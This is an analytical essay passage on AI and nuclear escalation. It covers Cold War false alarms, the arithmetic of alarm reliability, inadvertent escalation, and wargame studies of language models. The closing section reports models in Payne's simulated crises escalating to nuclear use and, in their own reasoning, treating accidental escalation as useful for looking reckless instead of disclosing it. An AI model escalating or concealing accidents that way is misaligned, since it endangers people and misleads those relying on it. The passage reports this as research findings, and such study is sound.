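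Johnson takes the argument further than Goldfarb and Lindsay do. All three use the OODA loop, the American military theorist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Goldfarb and Lindsay equate orienting with prediction, so in their view software can take over much of it. Johnson thinks it is the step that most needs a human, because Boyd thought that orientation drew on culture and experience and shaped what a commander noticed. Johnson concludes that AI cannot safely complement commanders' understanding of a strategic situation, let alone replace it. He also doubts that confining AI to tactical tasks would contain its effects, since tactical acts can have strategic consequences, as the charges dropped around B-59 nearly did.

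The conclusion is too strong. A program that correctly identified a broken sensor would help a commander understand the situation, regardless of the commander's own abilities. Johnson also relies on abilities that he says machines lack, such as creativity and inferring the best explanation from a few clues, and this part of his case weakens as software improves. But he is probably right that machine prediction and human decision are harder to separate than the diagram suggests, because somebody has to choose which predictions to ask for, and that choice already depends on what the person fears.

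### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a large-scale Soviet launch. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed it too. The attack was a training scenario, designed to look real, that had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert. Fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off, though the President was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. Relations with Moscow were poor, but there was no crisis that would have explained an attack. The officers rejected the warning after about six minutes.

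The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to doubt. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more, then none, and then a new attack. The Pentagon's screens showed different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines while officers again checked with the sensor stations, which again had detected nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a single chip in the equipment that carried warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the failed chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault caused another false alarm three days later.

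Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reportedly received a telephone call that night warning of 220 missiles, then a second warning of 2,200. He was about to wake Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Some accounts attach these calls to the alarm of November 1979, but the hour of the calls fits the June alarm better.

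On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Ground radars could not yet check the warning, because any missiles from the United States would take several more minutes to rise above the horizon. But Petrov had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and an attack with five made no sense to him. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and the operators watching the satellite's images could not see a missile. He reported a false alarm, though he later said that he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

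Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise American attack under Operation RYaN. An officer who reasoned only from the state of relations might well have believed the computer's false warning. Petrov's superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation whatever he had told them, so the claim that he saved the world calls for the same caution as the one about Arkhipov.

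These cases support human control less directly than people often think. Deciding that a warning is false means inferring a missing fact, which is prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. In 1979 and 1980 officers did this by comparing the warning with other sensors, a comparison a program could make in less than a second. The officers contributed by suspecting the warning computer itself. A program can check other machines, but a faulty program may accept its own bad output.

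Petrov's reasoning was harder to automate, but it could have been done. An engineer could have written a rule that discounted very small attacks, though apparently nobody had. An enemy who discovered such a rule could have begun with a small attack on the Soviet leadership. Unlike a fixed rule, an experienced officer can use a relevant fact that nobody thought to write down, but he needs the experience first. An article on War on the Rocks points out that a human supervisor is no safeguard if he cannot tell what the right answer would be, and that automation tends to deprive operators of the practice they need to learn this.

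### How much an alarm proves

Petrov combined what the satellites reported with what he already believed about American plans. A simple calculation shows how much such beliefs matter. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days the sensor would give about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 true ones. The chance that an alarm is true is therefore

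0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

The sensor misses only one attack in a hundred, but a leader who trusted its alarms would be wrong about 999 times out of 1,000.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 each day. A million such days would bring 1,000 attacks. The same sensor would detect 990 of them and give 999 false alarms, so about half of its alarms would be true. Its alarms would be more reliable than before only because an attack is more likely, not because the sensor is better.

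Engineers can also improve the sensor. Agahi describes one way to do so, which is to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. If this or some other method cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one day in 100,000, the results would be:

| Chance of attack on a given day | Alarm is true if false alarms come 1 day in 1,000 | Alarm is true if false alarms come 1 day in 100,000 |
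|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 0.1% | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% | about 99% |

Better sensors are clearly worth having, but in quiet times even the improved sensor's alarms are false ten times out of eleven. How likely an alarm is to be real depends heavily on the estimated daily chance of an attack, which is largely a political judgement about what another government wants and how desperate it is. A leader who mistakes an ordinary week for a severe crisis will treat an alarm with a 0.1 per cent chance of being real as if the chance were 50 per cent. The original false-alarm rate is not absurdly pessimistic, since the American system produced three serious false alarms between November 1979 and June 1980.

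Adding a second sensor of a different type helps as much as greatly improving the first. If two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and fail for unrelated reasons, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. Even in quiet times, the chance that a reported attack is real rises from 0.1 per cent when one sensor reports it to about 50 per cent when both do. This is why officers in 1979 turned to the radars. The benefit disappears if both signals pass through the same computer and the fault is in that computer, as it was with the training scenario and the failed chip.

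Petrov's point about the five missiles fits the calculation too. In the severe crisis with the ordinary sensor, an alarm is true about half the time. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms show so few, the small number is 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. The chance that this alarm is true then falls from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. Petrov presumably did no such arithmetic and could not have known the numbers, but he had a rough idea that so few missiles made a false alarm more likely.

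### The Vincennes, and alarms that ended well

People also reject good information. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis radar system recorded the airliner climbing, and the airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. About seven minutes after takeoff, Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire.

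The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought stress and expectation had led crew members to fit the data, without realising it, to the attack they feared. The crew had reason to fear one, since a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, which had not defended itself. In the terms of the calculation, the crew began with a high estimate of the chance of attack and then misread the evidence that should have lowered it. The system's design also contributed, because the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and operators had to work it out from successive altitude readings during a battle.

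Knowledge of the wider situation helped Petrov and misled the crew of the *Vincennes*. A program that refused to fire at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared the 290 people on board. It would also have let Iran attack American ships with fighters that climbed and sent civilian codes. This risk does not excuse the decision to fire, but it explains why a navy might hesitate to adopt such a rule, and why the case does not simply show that software should decide.

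The false nuclear alarms are weak evidence for a different reason. They all ended well, and if one had led to nuclear war, few historians would have survived to study it. Three successes are also too few to show how reliable people are. Even if officers wrongly believed one serious false alarm in five, an error rate nobody would accept in a warning computer, they would still get three in a row right about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

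The record shows that an automatic response connected to the screens of November 1979 would have reacted to a false alarm. A fairer comparison is with an automatic system that waited for radars and satellites to agree, which would probably not have launched during the American false alarms. Nobody can calculate how such a system would have handled faults its designers had not imagined. The same uncertainty applies to people, but in the three known cases they had a few minutes to puzzle over the warnings.

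### What better forecasts would leave undecided

People forecast politics poorly. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight real conflicts. Experts relying on unaided judgement did little better than novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which examines overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, explains why they seldom learn how well they forecast. If a general gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have been wrong or merely unlucky. Only a long series of forecasts can show which, and such a series is hard to collect because important events are rare, officials seldom state numbers, and the most important judgements are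 often secret.

Software can now forecast politics, and it has improved sharply. In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which entrants put probabilities on questions about world events. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* argues that forecasting methods in general are now good enough that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore them, although they often do. A leader facing a crisis should probably want the best available machine forecast alongside her own staff's estimates, particularly if she can see where they disagree.

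This progress weakens the argument from rare cases and deceptive enemies, which is about how well anyone can predict, most clearly for questions like those in tournaments. Organisers can score an entrant on hundreds of these questions within months, because most are settled soon. Forecasts of nuclear attack are much harder to score. Suppose there have been 100 dangerous days since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and that one forecaster put the chance of an attack on each of those days at one in 1,000 while another put it at one in a million. Even if the higher estimate was right, there was a 90 per cent chance that all 100 days would pass without an attack, so the absence of one gives almost no reason to prefer either estimate. Yet the chance that an alarm is real would be 0.1 per cent using the lower estimate and 50 per cent using the higher.

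A good record on ordinary questions may carry over to rare ones, but nobody can confirm that it does. A staff can, however, show the leader where a number came from. In *Fighting with Data*, a US military monograph, Pfaff (2026) proposes assessing systems partly by whether they support sound reasoning under uncertainty. A screen that showed a 50 per cent chance of attack would fail such a test if it hid the assumption that the daily chance was one in 1,000. A president who had spoken to the other side's leader that morning might have good grounds to question that assumption.

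Leaders also need forecasts of what would follow from each of their options, such as how Moscow would respond if a president sent bombers into the air or kept them on the ground. She can take only one option, so nobody can ever check whether the forecast for the other was right.

Suppose, though, that the forecast is perfect in the only way a forecast can be, and that of all the alarms it rates at 50 per cent exactly half are real. The leader still has to decide whether 50 per cent is enough. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, W the harm of launching in response to a false alarm, and D the extra harm of waiting if the alarm is true. Launching at once is the better choice only if

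p × D > (1 − p) × W

If a leader thinks the two harms are equal, she should launch when p is above 50 per cent. If she thinks starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times worse than answering a real attack late, p has to exceed 99 per cent. If a state has missile submarines at sea, D is comparatively small because they would survive the first strike, so the state can wait. Sensors and forecasts can't supply W and D, although forecasts of casualties would help a leader think about them. Deciding how bad each harm would be is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgement. Johnson lists other questions of this type, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace.

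A leader could settle W and D in advance and let software apply the rule, as she could with the ratio between an ally and a nuclear war. But she would lose options, because the formula allows only launching and waiting, and a real crisis offers many more choices. In November 1979, American fighters and the President's command aircraft took off while officers were still checking the warning. Such precautions do little harm if the alarm is false and the other side does not notice them. If Soviet officers did notice, they would have had to decide what the take-offs meant without knowing that a training scenario had caused the American alarm.

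## How escalation happens when neither side wants it

Conventional fighting between nuclear-armed states can cause the kind of misunderstanding that the American take-offs of November 1979 risked, but on a much larger scale. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the American political scientist Barry Posen warned that a major conventional war between the superpowers could push their leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. Posen was writing about submarines, aircraft and people. AI could make such misunderstandings more common or leave less time to correct them, although in some uses it may do the opposite.

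### Conventional attacks and nuclear fears

Posen's example was NATO's northern flank, around Norway and the Soviet Arctic coast. In a war, American submarines would have gone there to sink the Soviet attack submarines that threatened convoys to Europe. The Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines in the same waters, and a crew using sonar could not always tell one type from the other, so the Americans would probably have sunk some missile submarines too. Soviet leaders would have seen part of their nuclear force destroyed without knowing whether the Americans meant to destroy the rest. If they feared that the Americans did, they would have had a reason to use their nuclear weapons before losing them.

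This would be inadvertent escalation, since the Americans would have meant only to protect their convoys. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen extends the argument to fighting on land and in the air. In his account, conventional war produces pressure to use nuclear weapons in the normal course of events, even if nothing malfunctions and no leader prefers nuclear war.

Some missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that an enemy who sees a state preparing these weapons for a conventional strike cannot be sure which warheads they carry, and may decide to use nuclear weapons first.

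Soviet leaders had some reason to fear for their submarines. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, estimated that only 15 to 18 per cent of them were normally at sea. A spy ring with access to US Navy secrets had also told Moscow how often the Americans succeeded in tracking the submarines.

The war in Ukraine offers a partial test of Posen's theory. In 2024 Ukrainian drones hit radar sites in Russia's nuclear warning network, and in June 2025 they destroyed or damaged strategic bombers on Russian airfields. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is evidence against any claim that such attacks lead quickly to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a disarming nuclear strike would follow. Moscow would have had more reason to fear one if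 the United States had carried out the same attacks.

AI could create Posen's problem in peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) is by John Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system. He worries about software that could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the forces a state relies on to survive a first strike. He thinks a state that lost confidence in these forces would have a stronger incentive to strike first in a crisis. The state doing the searching may only want better warning, but the other side cannot observe its motive.

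### Wrong assessments

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that military AI could cause inadvertent escalation by giving leaders bad information. This could happen if systems are insecure, inadequately trained or applied to the wrong type of problem.

In a hypothetical case, image-recognition software mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for missile launchers leaving their base. The president then reads in a staff summary that the enemy is dispersing its missiles, as it would before a war, and puts her own forces on alert. The enemy sees the alert and really does disperse its missiles. By the time an analyst discovers that the launchers were fuel trucks, new satellite images show the dispersed missiles and seem to confirm that the summary was right all along.

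People made every decision in this example, but none of them knew there was a doubtful image to question. Shanahan fears that leaders may not realise how much AI has shaped their understanding of events, especially if it is part of an ordinary intelligence system outside nuclear command. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president would then know where to look for a mistake, but would still need enough time to check.

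### Two systems that react to each other

Financial markets are the usual example of automated systems making each other's behaviour worse. On 6 May 2010 an American fund used a program to sell a very large number of stock-market futures. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, and prices fell faster. The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes. The futures exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price began to recover, and the index regained most of the loss within about twenty minutes.

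Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has argued that opposing military systems could produce a "flash war" in a similar way. Suppose two states fly armed drones along a disputed border, and each state's software is allowed to defend its drones without human approval. A drone from the first state turns towards one from the second to identify it. The second state's software classifies the turn as an attack and jams the drone. The first state's software classifies the jamming as an attack and fires at the jammer, and missiles soon hit both states' airfields. Both programs have followed their instructions, but no one in authority has decided to start a war, so this is accidental escalation.

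Neither state could have tested the two programs together, because each keeps its software secret. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania adds that the 2010 stock market crash happened in a tightly regulated market, where programs should be easier to predict than on a battlefield. No institution can halt both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

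The comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger in some respects. A trading program can sell thousands of contracts in a second, while a missile takes minutes to arrive and an air force has a limited supply of them. Governments also have to authorize their systems to fire. Flash wars are therefore most plausible in cyber operations, jamming and close-range drone combat, where effects are almost immediate. The greater danger may be that such an exchange starts a crisis that people then have to manage without knowing who began it.

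Automated systems may also miss an attempt to calm things down. Assaad and Williams cite a wargame by Wong and colleagues in which AI-enabled systems were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, which made escalation more likely. A pilot who turns away at the last moment may be offering the other side a chance to back down, but a program that records only his distance and speed will not recognize the offer.

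### Less time to consult and signal

The faster an enemy can strike, the less time a leader has to decide. If software helps one state plan an attack in hours instead of weeks, the other state has to be ready sooner, even if nobody has decided to attack it.

Governments may respond to such pressure as the Soviet Union did in the early 1980s, when the cause was missiles rather than AI. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to respond to a surprise attack. In that time they would have had to confer, agree and issue orders, probably on the way to a bunker. The Soviet navy cut the launch preparation time of its duty missile submarines from four hours to twenty minutes.

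Moscow also gained the power to send its allies' forces to war without consulting them, under an agreement that the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, secretly signed in August 1981. The board's sources said that Soviet officials feared consultation would take too long in a fast-moving crisis. The allies therefore lost a chance to object to a mistaken decision for war.

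Signals also take time to work. When a government moves bombers to show resolve, it relies on the other government to notice, discuss what the move means and perhaps offer something in return. If the other side's forces respond within minutes, they may start a fight before anyone has understood the signal. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, proposes that states share information and notify each other about AI-enabled systems, which would give officials at least some idea of which systems they were facing.

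### Doubt about one's own systems

A leader may also escalate because she no longer trusts her own equipment. Suppose technicians find that someone has altered the data used to train a program that routes orders to missile crews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* explains that poisoned data can leave a hidden backdoor in a model, and that large models are so hard to inspect that the damage may spread unnoticed. The technicians may be unable to tell the leader whether the alteration they found was the only one.

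A leader who finds an intruder in her military's command network must decide whether to act at once. Her orders will probably reach the crews now, but they may not if she waits until she needs them to. CSET warns that such doubts could drive leaders towards deliberate escalation when war already seems imminent. The intruder may have wanted only to spy, but an intrusion for spying can look much like preparation for sabotage.

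Doubt can also make people more careful, as it did when American officers suspected their own warning computers in 1979 and 1980. The effect probably depends on which system is in doubt. A leader who doubts her ability to retaliate has a reason to act early, while one who doubts an alarm has a reason to wait. Distrust of the sensors can support either choice, because it makes an alarm less convincing and the absence of one less reassuring.

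### A simple model of replies

A small calculation shows how speed and misunderstanding work together. It is only an illustration. Suppose that each side answers the other's last move with one *r* times as large. If the first move has a size of 1, the size after *n* replies is

size = *r*ⁿ

| Number of replies | Size if *r* = 0.8 | Size if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
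| 10 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| 24 | 0.005 | 79 |

If each reply is 0.8 times as large as the one before, the exchange dies away. If each is 1.2 times as large, the exchange grows, and faster replies make it grow faster. After a day, it is 1.2 times as large with one reply a day, but about 80 times as large with one reply an hour.

Wrong assessments can raise *r* above 1 even if nobody wants to escalate. If both governments want to match each other's moves exactly, but each sees the other's moves as 20 per cent larger than they are, each will reply with a move 1.2 times as large as the one it is answering. Each will also believe that the other is escalating.

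Speed does not change *r*, the size of each reply relative to the move before it. If *r* is 0.8, faster replies only end the exchange sooner. But if *r* is above 1, faster replies leave people less time to discover this and lower it. Suppose a move ten times the size of the first would mean full-scale war. If *r* is 1.2, the thirteenth reply passes that point. At one reply a minute, the two sides have 13 minutes. At one reply a day they have 13 days, which is as long as Kennedy had between seeing the photographs of the missiles in Cuba and hearing that Khrushchev would remove them.

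Real crises differ from this model in several ways. States do not measure bombed embassies and sunk ships on one scale, and *r* may fall as leaders become more frightened. It may also differ between the two sides. If *r* is 1.2 for one side and 0.8 for the other, each full round multiplies the size of the replies by 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies away. One side's restraint can therefore offset some escalation by the other.

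Above all, leaders can pause. On 27 October 1962, the day American ships dropped charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that if this happened, the United States would destroy the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait. An automatic system applying the advisers' rule would have attacked the site, probably killing Soviet soldiers, the day before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

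### Operation RYaN

The best-known case of a computer that may have fed leaders' fears of an attack comes from the KGB's Operation RYaN in the early 1980s. The operation was meant to warn Soviet leaders of a nuclear missile attack, and its name came from the Russian words for one. A CIA monograph (1997) traces the operation partly to memories of Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB began running the programme's computer model in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data, based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people kept the data up to date, and the Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, is said to have received monthly reports.

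The model measured Soviet power relative to American power, though people often describe it as an estimate of how likely an attack was. The KGB fixed American power at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, comfortable at 70, and in danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military leaders were to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

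KGB analysts linked this score to an American attack by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Better data would have made the score more accurate but would not have tested that assumption. The early 1950s provided some evidence against it, since the Americans had a far larger nuclear advantage then and did not attack.

The board suspected that the model's scientific appearance appealed to Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers. But it admitted that the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear, and it found no evidence that anyone had connected the score to military plans.

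KGB officers abroad also collected signs that an attack was coming. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, lists some that Soviet and allied intelligence considered: unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums sending their treasures away. Each has innocent explanations. In Miles's summary, the board thought that nervous leaders had asked for more of these reports, which had then made them more nervous. In such a cycle, warnings increase because headquarters is looking harder, even if the enemy's behaviour stays the same.

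Miles doubts that RYaN had much influence. He argues, using archives from the Soviet Union's former allies, that it was still a research project in 1983. Intelligence officials did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues in October 1983 that the central decisions about the programme had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

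These accounts are hard to reconcile. The board may have been describing a working model of the balance of power, and Miles an unfinished system for spotting preparations for an attack. Either way, nobody has produced a document showing that Soviet leaders made a decision because of the computer's output.

### Did Able Archer 83 nearly cause a war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany. NATO answered with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and when these failed to stop the invasion, it launched an all-out attack. The exercise came ten weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and just before new American missiles were due to arrive in Europe.

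Some writers believe the exercise brought the world close to nuclear war. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, a review of a book by the British historian Taylor Downing, puts the danger higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the case comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He remembered urgent telegrams from Moscow suggesting the exercise might be cover for a real attack. The fear was at least conceivable, because the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

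The board also cited American intelligence that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert, and said it had previously seen some of the Soviet measures only in real crises. The exercise was also more realistic than an office rehearsal, with some American aircraft leaving their hangars carrying dummy nuclear warheads. The board concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

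Miles thinks the near-war story is wrong. He finds no sign in the available documents that Soviet or allied leaders considered the exercise a disguised attack or discussed striking first. NATO held the exercise every year, and Warsaw Pact intelligence knew its purpose. Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention it, although they describe the downing of the airliner as a very dangerous moment. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had told the head of East German intelligence two years earlier that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

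Neither side of this debate has complete evidence. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so the telegrams that Gordievsky described could still exist. But public Soviet statements of fear prove little, because the CIA monograph found that the Kremlin exploited the scare for domestic purposes. Perhaps the most likely account is that Soviet forces took real precautions while the leaders never came close to ordering an attack. If so, the case supports the claim that an exercise can alarm an opponent, but it is weak evidence that a computer's false assessment nearly caused a war.

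Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, saw that Soviet forces had raised their alert level but advised against raising the American one in response. In the model's terms, his response was zero, and the exchange stopped there. The board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them that the Soviets might be afraid. A program that matched every rise in the enemy's readiness would have given the Soviets a further reason for alarm.

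### When AI gives leaders more time

Many officials and analysts who worry about escalation also expect AI to reduce it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests that AI could detect an incoming attack sooner and combine intelligence reports faster. Even a few extra minutes might help a president choose between responding at once and riding out the attack. Chris McGuire, another former official, thinks early-warning systems would benefit greatly from AI, but he wants the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

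Better assessments could also slow an exchange by lowering the model's *r*. Suppose that each side wants to answer with a move only 90 per cent as large as the one it sees, but sees every move as 20 per cent larger than it is. Then *r* is 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, and the exchange grows although both sides are trying to calm it. If software that made no decisions itself cut the overestimate to 5 per cent, *r* would fall to 0.9 × 1.05, or about 0.95, and the exchange would die away.

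There is some evidence that AI can provide early warning. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, says it helped American analysts foresee Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine months in advance, so Washington could warn other governments. But Russia wanted that war, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI can correct a false fear, which requires an analyst to show that an attack is not coming.

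In 1984 American intelligence analysts told President Reagan firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought they should instead have set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour, estimated its probability, and stated the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Even if Soviet expressions of fear were probably propaganda, the potential harm from ignoring a real fear was so great that it might have justified a less provocative exercise. Software could help produce such a list, but a program that returned only the most likely explanation would repeat the analysts' mistake.

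Time gained from better sensors may not last. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building new radars and satellites, and by 1983 these had increased its warning of American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. The Soviets then calculated that the new Pershing II missiles in West Germany had cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. But the Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres, not the 2,500 that Warsaw Pact sources credited it with, and could not reach Moscow. With an accurate estimate of its range, Soviet leaders would have known they still had much of the time they thought they had lost.

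AI used for sensing tends to give its owner more time, while AI used to find and strike an opponent's forces leaves the opponent less. Some systems may do both. Flournoy describes software from Rhombus Power, a company she advises, that helps US Strategic Command notice movements of nuclear-armed missiles that had often evaded detection. An American officer would see this as better warning, but a Russian or Chinese officer might conclude that the Americans can now find the missiles his country was relying on to survive a first strike.

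Extra minutes help most if a state has a secure second strike, meaning forces that can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that expects to lose its forces may use the minutes to launch them. Political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second strike, the less likely they will be to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. He presents this as an early judgement because nuclear forces have little experience with AI.

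AI is likely to reduce the danger of unwanted escalation when it improves warning, both sides' forces could survive an attack, and people use the time it saves to check and talk. It is likely to increase the danger when it makes those forces easier to find or lets systems respond before anyone has checked the warning. Shanahan recognises both effects but thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing people's part in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

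There appears to be no public evidence that an AI system has caused a war. In January 2026 Assaad and Williams wrote that, to their knowledge, governments did not use AI decision-support systems to decide whether to go to war, except indirectly through intelligence. The Iran war began the next month, and nothing published since shows that its reported AI-generated target lists caused it. Evidence of such influence might take a long time to become public. The board's report on Able Archer stayed secret for 25 years, and historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed that week.

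## How language models behave in simulated crises

Real cases offer little evidence, so researchers have put language models into invented crises and recorded what they choose. A researcher can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. The experiments suggest that a model's answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. They give weaker support to the interpretation in most press coverage, that AI is eager to use nuclear weapons.

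### Two experiments from 2024

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues built a simulated world in which a single language model played all eight countries in each game. Each country had its own history and aims, and on each of 14 simulated days it chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each game began in peace, with an invasion, or with a cyber attack. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, all five models escalated early, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and Rivera's team found no pattern that would have predicted the sudden jumps in escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and its developers train it to give more of the answers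 that scored well.

Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison with people was valuable, but most later studies have not included one.

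### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the experiment that made headlines. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The states were fictional but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

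Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the other side's next move. It then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice first. The actions came from a ladder of 30 rungs that Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne numbered the rungs from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities), but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

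Two rules shaped the results. The first was the scoring rule. The side that took the more escalatory action in a turn gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was wider. A side won once it had gained enough territory, and otherwise the side ahead at the last turn won. The second rule produced accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The other side saw only the higher action and did not learn that it was unintended.

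The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. Each percentage is based on 14 appearances, so a single game changes it by about seven percentage points.

| Model | Nuclear signals (125 or above) | Tactical use (450 or above) | Strategic threats (850 or above) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
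| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, although its results make it appear the most prone to it. In both games where it reached that level, an accident escalated the action it had chosen. In one, it chose a final nuclear warning, at 950, and the accident moved it up one rung to 1,000. In the other, it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, at 725, and the accident moved it up three rungs. In its written reasoning that turn, it had described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose scenario warned of an imminent enemy strike.

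The two GPT-5.2 wars were accidental escalation in the sense used earlier, although an accident could take the model to 1,000 only because it had already climbed so high. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models responsible could have told their opponents that the moves were unintended, but none did. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the accident as an opportunity, because the other side might now think them reckless. A government would often have good reason to explain an accident, as Clinton did after the bombing in Belgrade.

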